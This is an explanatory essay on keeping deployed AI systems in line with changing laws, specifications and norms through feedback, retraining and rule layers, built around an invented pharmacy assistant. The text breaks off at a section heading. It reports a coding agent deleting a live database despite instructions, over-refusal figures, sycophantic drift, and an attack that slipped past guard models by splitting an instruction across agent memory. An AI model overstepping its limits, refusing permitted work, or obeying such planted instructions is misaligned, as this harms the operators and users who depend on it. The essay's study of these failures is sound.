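# Keeping deployed AI systems in line with changing standards through user feedback, retraining and user education

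## How a deployed AI system and its standard come apart

An AI system is deployed once an organisation, its operator, has put it to real use, for example as a chat assistant on a shop's website or a program that drafts letters for a hospital. People then hold it to a standard, meaning whatever the system ought to do at a given date. That standard changes as legislatures pass laws, operators rewrite their own rules, and the public changes its mind about what it wants. A deployed system does not adapt to these changes on its own, so somebody has to notice when it no longer meets the standard and correct it. Operators commonly gather ratings and complaints from users, retrain or re-instruct the system based on what they find, and explain to users what it can and cannot do. This process can keep a system close to its standard, but it can also move the system further away while the ratings improve.

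### What the operator is running

Most AI systems that people talk to are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece at a time. The program uses a neural network, a web of simple computing units. The strengths of the connections between units are numbers called weights, and they largely determine the model's output for a given input. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and other parts.

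One of the parts around the model is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. It might give the assistant a name and a tone, and list topics to avoid. The operator can change it by editing the text, and the edit takes effect in the next conversation, whereas changing the model's weights requires training.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers have the network predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and adjust its weights to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue a text, but it cannot yet follow instructions or hold a conversation, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of methods for updating language models.

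Post-training turns the model into an assistant. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its engineers first fine-tune the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, which shifts the weights towards producing similar answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers to a prompt and the engineers score each answer with a set of reward signals (numbers that rate a response). They adjust the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Different signals measure whether an answer is correct, is safe, fits the company's written rules or is liked by users. The choice of signals and how much each one counts shape the model's behaviour.

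A trained model has no line of code that stores a given rule. To change its behaviour, an engineer revises the training examples or the scores and retrains it, but can't be certain what else will be affected.

Many operators never train the models they deploy. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a 2025 study of deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), found that 14 of the 20 cases in its small sample used off-the-shelf models with no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The teams in those cases steered the models with prompts. Teams told the researchers that a fine-tuned model takes a lot of work and that they must pay to retrain it whenever the underlying model changes version.

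A deployed model's weights don't change between training runs. A user's corrections in one conversation therefore don't carry over to the next unless the operator has added a memory feature.

### Three kinds of standard

Changes in standards are easiest to see in law. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Nobody may market, put into service or use a system that generates such content in the EU, and breaches can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). An image generator capable of producing this content could therefore have come under the ban that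 day without any change to its weights.

A behaviour specification is an operator's written, dated statement of how its system should behave. OpenAI publishes one, the Model Spec, and explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wrote the document mainly for people, so that staff and outsiders can tell whether a behaviour is intended or a fault. OpenAI revises the text often. The revision of 18 August 2026, recorded in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, clarified how assistants should handle false premises in a question, added to the principles on relational interactions with teenagers, and removed guidance that only older models had needed. A small operator's specification may be two pages in a shared folder and still serve the same purpose.

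Social norms are harder to pin down because nobody publishes them and they have no starting date. Chen and colleagues describe the notion of desirable behaviour as "dynamic and sometimes contested". For example, an answer that people in one culture have come to prefer may break a norm that people elsewhere still hold. An operator has to infer such norms from how people react, which is a large part of why user feedback is appealing. It then has to write them into its specification to act on them consistently.

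### Lag, drift and changing use

A system that met its standard in January can fail to meet it in June because the standard changed, people began using the system for something else, or the model changed.

Lag is the gap between a changed standard and a system that has not yet been updated to meet it. In an invented example, a pharmacy chain's chat assistant handles 200,000 conversations a week, of which 4,000 concern children's doses. When a parent enters a medicine and the child's weight, the assistant gives a dose in millilitres. From a set date, a new rule requires it to refer such questions to a pharmacist. The assistant still calculates doses as accurately as before, but unless someone changes it, it will break the rule 4,000 times a week.

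Some lag is deliberate. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present, so its models trail the document in at least a few areas at any time. An operator can accept this lag when it sets its own target, but not when it has to meet a legal deadline.

Drift occurs when the system's behaviour moves away from the standard, whether or not the standard has changed. The best-known example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which led ChatGPT to flatter and validate its users. The two problems need different remedies. If last week's update caused drift, going back to the previous version will usually fix it. Going back doesn't help the pharmacy, because its previous version also gives out doses.

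A change in how people use a system can expose a gap between its behavior and its standard. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that people had started to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Even if the rules and the weights had not changed, more conversations would have involved an area the company had not tested very carefully. Such gaps may have existed since the system was first deployed. OpenAI points out that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and that the fault then appears only in situations unlike those it was trained on.

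The research literature cuts the matter up differently, and its vocabulary can mislead. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, collect four terms:

- covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answer to each input does not;
- concept drift, where the right answer to the same input changes;
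- prompt drift, where users' ways of interacting with the system change;
- alignment drift, where a model that has stayed the same falls behind shifting safety or cultural standards.

Alignment drift in this sense means that the model lags behind a changed standard. The name is misleading because the model itself has not changed. The pharmacy's problem is also a case of concept drift, because the same question from the same parent now has a different right answer.

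### Going round the loop

An operator brings a system back to its standard in seven steps: notice, interpret, decide, change, test, release and tell users. The operator then starts again, because the release produces new things to notice.

The pharmacy can easily notice the change because its rule came with a date. Other changes are harder to notice. Software can often detect a shift in the questions by comparing recent ones with older ones, without anyone having to mark them. It is harder to discover that the right answers have changed. Afdideh and colleagues note that fixing this typically takes labelled data, which are examples that somebody has marked with the correct answer, and that these are costly. So operators also watch complaints, ratings and performance figures. Monitoring after sale is a legal duty for some products, including medical devices in the EU.

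Interpreting means working out what changed and what the standard now requires. The pharmacy, for example, has to decide whether its rule covers a father who asks only how many hours to leave between doses, a sixteen-year-old asking on her own behalf, or a question about a vitamin. Lawmakers do not always settle such points before a rule takes effect. When the EU's ban on non-consensual intimate imagery began to apply, the Commission's guidelines on it were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, as The Brussels Times reported.

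Someone with the authority then has to make a decision and record it, with the date, in the behaviour specification. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and people from several departments approve the final text. Writing the rule down tends to expose conflicts with existing rules. For example, the pharmacy's specification might already require the assistant to answer customers fully and not send them elsewhere. Chen and colleagues distinguish this sort of conflict, in which two current rules are incompatible, from forgetting, in which training damages a behaviour that used to be right. They find that most current methods for updating a model's alignment deal only with forgetting. That seems unsurprising, because a training method can protect an old behaviour, but a person has to decide which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

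The change may be a new system prompt, a round of training, or a filter that intercepts dose questions before they reach the model. Testing then has to check whether the assistant now refers the 4,000 conversations and still handles the other 196,000 as well as before. A careful operator releases the result to a small share of users first and keeps the old version available.

Telling users about a rule change is the easiest step to skip. If an assistant gives a mother a figure in March and, under a new rule, a referral in April without explaining why, she may reasonably conclude that it is broken and press the thumbs-down button. The operator then receives feedback that looks like evidence against the new rule.

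### Loops that shrink an error and loops that enlarge it

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) analyses feedback loops with the mathematics that engineers use for systems that change over time. It defines a feedback loop more strictly than everyday usage does, as a process in which a system's output returns to it as input. If the pharmacy trained its assistant only on example referrals that its pharmacists had written from the rulebook, there would be no loop through the training data, because the assistant's answers would not affect that data. A loop forms when people judge those answers and the operator trains the assistant on the judgments.

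A feedback loop is corrective if it makes an error smaller each round and self-reinforcing if it makes the error larger. (Engineers call these negative and positive feedback, which causes confusion because other writers use "negative feedback loop" for any loop with bad results.) The same process of feedback and retraining can do either. Suppose the pharmacy has rewritten its system prompt, and the assistant now refers 3,000 of the 4,000 weekly conversations about children's doses but still answers the other 1,000 directly. In each round, the operator collects judgments on the answers, trains the model towards the better-judged ones, and releases the new version.

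If pharmacists judge the responses by applying the rule, each round halves the number of direct answers. Many parents want a number at two in the morning and mark referrals down, so if parents are the judges instead, each round increases direct answers by half.

| Direct answers per week | Pharmacists judge | Parents judge |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After round 1 | 500 | 1,500 |
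| After round 2 | 250 | 2,250 |
| After round 3 | 125 | 3,375 |

The training code could be identical in both columns. The error after each round is $e_{n+1} = g\,e_n$, where $g$ is 0.5 in the pharmacists' column and 1.5 in the parents'. Both values are made up for illustration. The error shrinks whenever $g$ is below 1 and grows whenever it is above 1, and here that depends on whether the judges are applying the standard or something else.

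A fourth round in the parents' column would give 5,063 direct answers, but there are only 4,000 conversations, so the growth has to level off. Pagan and colleagues point out that limits of this kind can make a self-reinforcing loop stable. The pharmacy's figures would then stop moving, with nearly every parent getting a dose and hardly anyone a referral, so an operator would be wrong to take steady figures as a sign that the system was working well.

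Pagan and colleagues produced both outcomes in simulations of a recommender, a program that picks which users to show a particular item. In one run, users who got no recommendation left the platform, and each new user was more likely to come from whichever of two groups was already larger. The group that started with less interest in the item shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. In another run, the program at first underestimated one group's interest, but clicks on its recommendations corrected the estimate until the error had almost vanished. The researchers chose the starting conditions to produce each effect, so the runs show that both can happen but not how often either does in practice.

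A loop that corrects in the right direction can still enlarge an error if it corrects too much. Alarmed by 1,000 missed referrals, the operator might train so aggressively that the next version misses none but needlessly sends 1,500 adults to the counter over questions about their own hay fever tablets. An equally aggressive correction then produces 2,250 missed referrals. In the formula, $g$ is now −1.5, so the error changes sign and grows by half each round. Smaller changes per round would prevent this, provided the operator counts needless referrals as well as missed ones.

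## Putting a changed standard into the system

A new rule usually reaches an operator as a sentence in a statute or memo, and software can't enforce it in that form. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), a survey of how applications built on language models enforce rules, separates laws from all other kinds of policy because someone has to break a law down into smaller requirements before a machine can apply it.

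### From a rule to a set of tests

The pharmacy chain starts by writing its new rule into the behaviour specification as a dated clause:

> Clause 14 is in force from 1 April. The assistant does not state or work out a dose of any medicine for a person under 16, and refers the question to a pharmacist. "Dose" includes the time between doses. The clause applies whoever is asking. It does not apply to vitamins sold as food, or to questions about storage or side effects. As an exception, if a child may have taken too much, the assistant gives the emergency number before anything else.

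The wording settles the doubtful cases. The father asking about the hours between doses gets a referral, while the sixteen-year-old asking for herself and the customer asking about a vitamin get answers. Another company might have decided these cases differently, but any two members of staff can now read the clause and reach the same decision.

Next, a pharmacist writes 400 test questions and marks each with the response the clause requires. The assistant must refer 300 of them. These vary as real questions do. Some give a weight but no age, some misspell the medicine, and some mention the child only in the third message. The other 100 look similar but fall outside the clause. For example, a small woman gives her own weight as 45 kilos, or a mother asks whether she can take ibuprofen herself while her son has a fever.

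Without those 100 questions, the easiest way to pass would be to refer everybody. Even with them, a single total can mislead, as these invented results show.

| Version of the assistant | Correctly referred, of 300 | Correctly answered, of 100 | Total, of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers every question | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Version A | 285 | 90 | 375 |
| Version B | 300 | 75 | 375 |

Versions A and B tie when their two scores are combined, so the operator has to keep the scores separate to see how the versions differ. If the test questions resemble real ones, version A would still break the rule in about 200 of the 4,000 weekly conversations about children's doses. Version B would rarely break it, but would turn away a quarter of the customers whose permitted questions look like forbidden ones.

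Even an assistant that passes all 300 tests could have a true failure rate of up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 40 breaches a week. The pharmacist also made up her questions, but the calculation assumes she drew them at random from real conversations.

Writing such tests by hand is slow when the rules run to many pages. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) automated the work in *BABELSAFE* for 17 regulatory sources from 13 jurisdictions. They used GPT-5 to extract the rules from each article in its original language. For each rule they generated a request that breaks it, then changed as little as possible to turn it into a permitted one. They also disguised forbidden requests as routine professional inquiries, and wrote permitted ones that mention a forbidden subject for a legitimate purpose. Five language models judged every item against its rule, and the team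 kept an item only if at least four agreed.

The extraction was stable. When the researchers repeated it five times in each of five languages, 98.6% of the rules kept their meaning on average. The labels are less certain. Human annotators agreed with them only 81.6% of the time, so a system that fails one of these tests may occasionally be right. The pharmacy has only 400 questions, so a second pharmacist can check every label.

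### How laboratories revise their specifications

Clause 14 will change again, and its tests will have to change with it, so both need a version history. OpenAI publishes one for its Model Spec. It issued at least five dated revisions between September 2025 and October 2026, with a changelog, and earlier versions, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of 27 October, remain available on their own dated pages. Someone complaining about an answer from November 2025 can look up the text that applied then.

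Several revisions followed a change in what people used the models for. According to its release notes, OpenAI added principles on limiting side effects in September 2025, after releasing an agent that acts on users' behalf. In October it extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, and in December it added principles for users under 18.

The revision of 29 October 2026 went further and reorganised OpenAI's Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI did this because models increasingly need judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI also added guidance on using context and memory proportionately,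 and dropped most of its detailed rules on style. It now wants style to follow each user's preferences and treats the user's comments as evidence of those preferences. But a model should not adopt a viewpoint merely because it predicts that the user would like to hear it.

OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect its updated model guidelines and said it was exploring new training methods, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

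Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main criticism is that several considerations already settle the answer in many of the new examples, so they don't teach a reader or a model what OpenAI wants in a difficult case. If he is right, the document has the same weakness as a test set without near misses.

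The public has had some say in these revisions. For an earlier one, OpenAI ran pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI reported that their responses led to some changes but did not yet reflect broad perspectives. In September 2025 it made several more changes based on public input, which it gathered through a process called Collective Alignment. OpenAI still approves the final text, so the public's role is mainly advisory.

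Anthropic publishes a comparable document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 21 January 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the text in training to produce synthetic examples and to rank responses (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). The company includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping with biological weapons, but otherwise prefers principles to rules. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand the reasons for a behaviour to use good judgment in new situations.

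A principle such as "take particular care with children" might well cover a case that clause 14 omits. But it would give the pharmacist no definite standard for marking her tests, which matters a lot when a rule has a legal deadline.

### Four places to make the change

Once the tests exist, the operator has to decide where to put the rule. The times below are rough estimates for a company like the pharmacy chain.

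| Place | Speed | Cost | Permanence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes to edit | Staff time, and extra text for the model to process in every conversation | Lasts until someone edits it, and can move to a new model | The model overlooks or misapplies the rule in some conversations |
| Separate filter or rule layer | Hours to edit, weeks to build | Engineering, and a further check on each message | Survives a change of model | Misses unusual wordings and blocks harmless ones |
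| Fine-tuning | Days to weeks | Examples, computing time and a full round of tests | Stays in one model's weights, and needs repeating for the next model | Needless refusals, or damage to other behaviour |
| Full retraining | Months | By far the highest | Lasts for the life of the new model | The rule changes again before the model is ready |

The obvious first place to put a changed standard is the system prompt, which OpenAI used in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational. This becomes harder when the prompt has to hold many rules. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that policy prompts in commercial use can already reach about 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text).

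A policy document's length may matter less than its structure. Liu and colleagues generated artificial policy documents and varied how deeply the rules nested conditions. With twelve kinds of task in the document, the model Qwen-3-32B succeeded 71% of the time when the rules had one level of conditions and 11% when they had three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 47% to zero. Newer models probably do better, but clause 14, one of many, already contains an age limit, an exemption for vitamins and an exception for overdoses.

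Fine-tuning on correct examples did not remove this difficulty. After training on between 1,000 and 30,000 worked examples, the models' success still fell by up to 46% as the nesting went from one level to three. The researchers' method adds a stage of training on paraphrases of the policy, questions about it, and simulated cases that depend on its harder conditions. This raised success rates and let them shorten the prompt by up to 97.3%. They also gave each policy an identifier, which a separate program would insert into the prompt to tell the model which policy to apply. An operator could use such identifiers to distinguish old versions of a rule from new ones, although the old rule would remain in the model's weights.

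Full retraining repeats all of post-training, and perhaps pre-training too, on data that reflects the new rule. Chen and colleagues consider even rerunning post-training alone impractical when a new regulation or newly discovered fault calls for one targeted correction. In practice, a developer can wait and include the rule in the next model it already plans to train. The pharmacy can't do this because it rents its model.

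### Training a written policy into the weights

Much of the delay in fine-tuning comes from collecting examples of the new behaviour. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to train directly from the text of a policy, without such examples.

First, a strong language model, such as GPT-5.4, receives the policy and instructions to write requests that would violate it. The requests should cover several kinds of violation and vary in severity and wording. For clause 14, the model might write a thousand different requests for a child's dose.

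Many of these requests will be useless, either because they make little sense or because the model already handles them correctly. The researchers therefore score each one. They use two copies of the model that they want to change. The "teacher" has the policy in its input and the "student" doesn't. Both answer the request $x$, and the researchers compute how probable each answer is according to the student:

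$$s(x) = \bar{\ell}_\theta(y_S \mid x) - \bar{\ell}_\theta(y_T \mid x)$$

Here $y_S$ is the student's answer, $y_T$ is the teacher's, and $\bar{\ell}_\theta$ is the average log probability the student assigns to each token. Suppose a user asks about ibuprofen for a toddler, and the student gives a dose in millilitres while the teacher gives a referral. If the student's answer averages −0.4 per token and the teacher's averages −2.1, the policy-sensitivity score is 1.7. If the student already gives a referral, the two averages might be −0.5 and −0.6, for a score of 0.1. The researchers keep the requests with the highest scores, where the policy makes the most difference.

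The last stage is distillation, which trains the student to reproduce the teacher's behaviour without the policy in its input. The student writes an answer $\hat{y}$ to a request. At each token, the researchers compare the probabilities that the two copies assign to whatever could come next, and adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

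$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\hat{y}}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, x)\;\|\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, x, C)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the teacher, $C$ is the policy, and $\hat{y}_{<t}$ is the part of the answer written so far. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals zero when they match. The sum is over the tokens of an answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over requests and answers.

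Suppose for simplicity that only two continuations are possible, a number or a referral. The student gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the teacher 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is $0.9\ln 9 + 0.1\ln\tfrac{1}{9} \approx 1.76$. After training, the student's probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, and the divergence has fallen to about 0.04. Because the student's probabilities come first in the formula, the penalty is heaviest where the student gives a high probability to something the teacher gives a very low one, which suits a prohibition. Training on the student's own answers also focuses the correction on mistakes the student actually makes.

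After each training step, the teacher's weights move a hundredth of the way towards the student's. Training took about 10 hours on one A100 chip for models with 7 billion weights and 16 hours for those with 14 billion.

For the main experiment, Wu and colleagues turned a risk-management profile from NIST, the US standards agency, into a policy of this kind. They measured how often each model gave harmful help on four benchmarks, two made up of plainly harmful requests and two of "jailbreaks", which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. They tested for over-refusal with XSTest, whose harmless questions resemble harmful ones (a typical one might be "How do I kill a Python process?"). They also tested knowledge, science and mathematics. All figures are percentages.

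| Model and method | Harmful help, average (lower is better) | Full answers to harmless XSTest questions | Knowledge, science and mathematics, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unchanged | 31.52 | 94.4 | 43.79 |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.29 | 85.2 | 44.86 |
| Fine-tuning on safe examples | 8.03 | 81.6 | 38.04 |
| PolicyAlign | 6.95 | 88.8 | 44.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, unchanged | 23.93 | 96.4 | 51.79 |
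| Policy in the prompt | 7.46 | 82.4 | 50.25 |
| Fine-tuning on safe examples | 3.65 | 80.0 | 46.73 |
| PolicyAlign | 2.99 | 90.4 | 52.07 |

PolicyAlign beat ordinary fine-tuning on all three averages for both models. It also beat the prompted model that served as its first teacher, possibly because the teacher improved along with the student. But it did not avoid over-refusal, as the share of harmless questions that the 7B model did not fully answer doubled from 5.6% to 11.2%. The method trains only on requests that violate the policy, so the student gets no direct training on where the policy stops. Adding permitted twins of these requests, like those in BABELSAFE, would be a natural thing to try.

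Nearly all the safety gain was in how the model handled jailbreaks. The unchanged 7B model gave harmful help with fewer than 3% of the plain requests, since its makers had already trained it to refuse them. The pharmacy's problem is different because its assistant must stop doing something that used to be correct. The tests in specialised fields may be a closer match. On one set of improper financial requests, PolicyAlign lowered the average harmfulness of the 7B model's answers from 4.29 to 2.21 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is still too high to satisfy a regulator. The model still answered 99.3% of harmless financial questions fully, compared with 85.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

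These models are small by current standards, and the study tested them on single-question benchmarks graded by other language models, without any customers. Wu and colleagues also assume a clear policy. They leave for future work policies that overlap, conflict or go through several versions, all of which operators with changing standards encounter.

### Keeping rules outside the model

A rule trained into a model's weights is hard to inspect and slow to replace. Madan (2025) argues in *ArGen* for writing rules as code in a separate layer, which an auditor can read and an operator can update. His layer follows the design of Open Policy Agent, a program that companies use to control access to their computer systems. He tried it on a medical information assistant with rules drawn from Dharmic ethics. One rule required the assistant to stay within its proper role, and he reports a 70.9% improvement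 in how well it did so.

That figure can't be credited to the separate layer alone, because ArGen also turns the policy checks into reward signals and trains the model on them. If the rule changes, an operator can rewrite the code in an afternoon, but the weights will still reflect the old rule until someone retrains the model. In the meantime, the model could offer doses that the code blocks.

Baracaldo makes a stronger case for enforcing rules outside the model. She calls a rule in a system prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the operator is asking the model to comply without any guarantee that it will. In one incident she cites, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions to change nothing. A conventional access control would have blocked the command regardless of what the agent produced. Such controls intercept each action at a fixed point in the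 application, check it against a separate store of rules, and allow or block it. Operators can change a rule by editing the store, without changing the model or the rest of the program.

How much this helps the pharmacy depends on how its assistant works out a dose. If the assistant calls a separate calculator and passes on the patient's age, a few lines of code can reject every call for anyone under 16. That part of the rule would then always hold, provided the age is right. But the model may also produce a dose from what it learned in training, without using the calculator. To catch those answers, the pharmacy needs a filter on the text itself, and fixed code is bad at judgments such as recognising that "my little one, 14 kilos" means a child.

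A second language model can make that judgment. Zhao and colleagues trained one, BABELGUARD-7B, that takes the text of a rule and a message as input and outputs whether the message breaks the rule, and why. The operator can change the rule without retraining the filter, but loses the guarantee, because the filter can make the same mistakes as any other language model. Baracaldo describes an attack that got past three such guards by hiding a forbidden instruction in fragments in an agent's memory. She advises using fixed code wherever a rule is definite enough, accepting less reliable methods for vague aims such as avoiding flattery, and never counting a single model as more than one layer of protection, however well trained it is.

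For clause 14, this suggests making changes in several places, in stages. On 1 April the pharmacy can change the prompt, block the calculator and switch on the filter. If the filter is catching too many answers, the pharmacy can later fine-tune the model so that the filter has fewer doses to stop, and keep the filter on for those that remain. More layers create more chances of conflict. Baracaldo gives the example of an agent that one policy forbids from sending emails and another requires to alert an emergency contact when a user is at risk of self-harm. She considers resolving such conflicts an open problem.

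### Staying close to approved behaviour

When an operator does train the model, it wants the new rule to take hold and everything else to stay as it was. Chen and colleagues express this as a single objective for what they call continual alignment:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}} = \mathcal{L}^{(t)}_{\mathrm{pref}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{<t}) - \gamma\,\mathcal{M}_{<t}$$

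The first term is large when the model's answers depart from current preferences, such as referring questions about children's doses. The second, $\mathcal{R}$, is large when the model, $\pi_\theta$, departs from the behaviour of earlier approved versions, $\pi_{<t}$. The optional third term rewards drawing on stored records of earlier preferences. $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ weight the second and third terms. If $\lambda$ is zero, the model is trained only on the new rule, which may damage earlier safety behaviour, while a very large $\lambda$ means the model hardly changes.

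No value of $\lambda$ is right for every question. As a simplified example, let $r$ be the share of children's dose questions that the assistant refers. The new rule requires $r = 1$ and the old approved behaviour was $r = 0$, so suppose the loss is $(1-r)^2 + \lambda r^2$, which is smallest at $r = 1/(1+\lambda)$. Even a modest $\lambda$ of 0.25 gives $r = 0.8$, which leaves 800 parents a week being given a dose instead of a referral. In the other 196,000 conversations, the old and new standards agree and the term only helps. The operator should therefore switch the term off within the scope of clause 14 and keep it elsewhere, which is possible only if somebody has written that scope down.

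Existing methods mostly adjust how much weight past training carries. CPPO, one of the methods Chen and colleagues review, reweights reinforcement learning to balance improvement against stability. Another, COPR, keeps new preference training close to targets from earlier stages. Chen and colleagues also suggest keeping safety rules in frozen layers of the network and putting changing preferences about helpfulness in small add-on modules. That might protect a safety rule from routine updates, but it would also make the rule hard to update when the rule itself had changed. They found no dedicated benchmark for alignment updates in which norms conflict, so an operator choosing $\lambda$ has to rely largely on its own tests.

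## Collecting user feedback and judging what it shows

The pharmacist made up her 400 test questions, so the company can't use them to learn how the assistant treats the people who write to it once clause 14 is in force. Feedback from those people is the obvious way to find out. Some give explicit feedback, a judgment they make on purpose by pressing a button or sending a complaint. Many more give implicit feedback through what they do next, such as asking the same thing again. Both kinds show the operator how certain users received an answer. The operator then has to work out how typical those users are and whether they judge answers by the same standard it does.

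### Ratings

Most chat assistants put rating buttons under each answer, but very few users press them. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted dislikes in a large Chinese assistant. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counted the heart emojis that people left on messages from Meta's chatbot. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covers a public website where an AI system comments on research papers.

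| Service | Form of rating | How often users gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chat assistant (Hong and colleagues) | Dislike | 65 times in 40,000 sessions (0.16%) |
| Meta AI (Han and colleagues) | Heart | About 0.1% of messages |
| Google's coding assistant (Nam and colleagues) | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Paper reviewer (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*) | Like or dislike | 407 likes (1.5%) and 283 dislikes (1.0%) |

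Feedback rates can be far higher when giving feedback is part of the job. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), eleven users had 111 conversations and submitted 96 pieces of feedback, one for each analysis they completed. The pharmacy can't expect that much feedback from a parent with a feverish child, but it might get it from its own pharmacists, who see what the assistant told a customer before referring her to them.

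A small number of ratings would be enough if the raters were representative of all users. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested what happens when they aren't. They took about 10,000 answers that GPT-4 had scored, 62.5% of them as good, and simulated users who rated some of them. The share of positive ratings was 2.5 points off the true figure when satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, but it fell to 26%, an error of 36 points, when dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond.

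The researchers' best correction brought the estimate back to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. It required rough figures for how often satisfied users respond and how much more often dissatisfied users do. Similar corrections without those figures were still off by 22 to 33 points. Morandi and Viswanathan believe an operator can get the figures from its own dashboard. That seems optimistic, because a dashboard counts the thumbs-up it receives but not the satisfied users who didn't respond.

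Operators also cannot assume that ratings always make a system look worse than it is. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, 76% of the ratings from October 2024 and 73% of those from November were positive. Most users left no rating, and their opinions are unknown.

The simulation also assumes that everyone who rates an answer judges it correctly. The correction therefore accounts for people who don't rate answers, but not for people who judge them by a different standard from the operator's. Meta had the second problem when Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which answers would receive a heart. The model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because people rarely react well to being refused. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only slightly. Hearts also clustered in companionable chat, recommendations and personal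 writing, so they are weak evidence of how well an assistant answers medical questions.

### Side-by-side choices

Some services show two answers to the same question and ask which is better. This removes one source of noise, since a habitually harsh rater is equally harsh on both. But it is unlikely to attract people who urgently need an answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, compared conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people come to test models, with conversations from WildChat, a free chat service people used for everyday tasks. The Arena conversations were shorter and had more trick questions and ill-defined tasks.

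A preference for one answer over another also doesn't show that either is acceptable, and even experts can struggle to choose. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tried to have people compare pairs of long technical answers, but the task was too hard because the annotators couldn't keep track of small details and didn't know enough about the topics.

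The pharmacy can't use the method to learn whether parents prefer a dose or a referral, because it would have to show them the dose, which clause 14 forbids. It can still ask them to choose between two wordings of a referral.

### What users do next

Users' behaviour provides much more feedback than their ratings do. In the 40,000 sessions that produced 65 dislikes, Hong and colleagues found 10,337 messages that repeated the previous request and 4,773 that rephrased it. They also flagged 756 cases of skimming, where the user replied too soon to have read the answer. They counted a reply as too soon if it came within 30 seconds and within 0.15 seconds per character of the answer. They calibrated these limits on a Chinese assistant. English conveys less meaning per character, so the same limits could flag English speakers who had read the whole answer.

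Everyone who uses the system supplies this kind of evidence, but it is hard to interpret. A father who repeats his question after a referral may have misunderstood it, or he may be hoping for a different reply. A mother who closes the chat may have gone to the counter or to a search engine, and the log looks the same in both cases. Hong and colleagues note that people share an answer both to recommend it and to complain about it. People who gave up on the assistant weeks ago leave no trace. Nam and colleagues excluded anyone with ten or fewer requests to avoid counting casual trials, which also removed people who tried the tool and disliked it.

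An operator could ask a language model to guess how the silent users felt. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on 1,000 answers with positive feedback signals and 1,000 with negative ones, and all 26 rated the answers too favourably. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the good answers and 62% of the bad ones. A model the researchers trained on user feedback recognised 72% of the bad ones.

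### Corrections in the conversation

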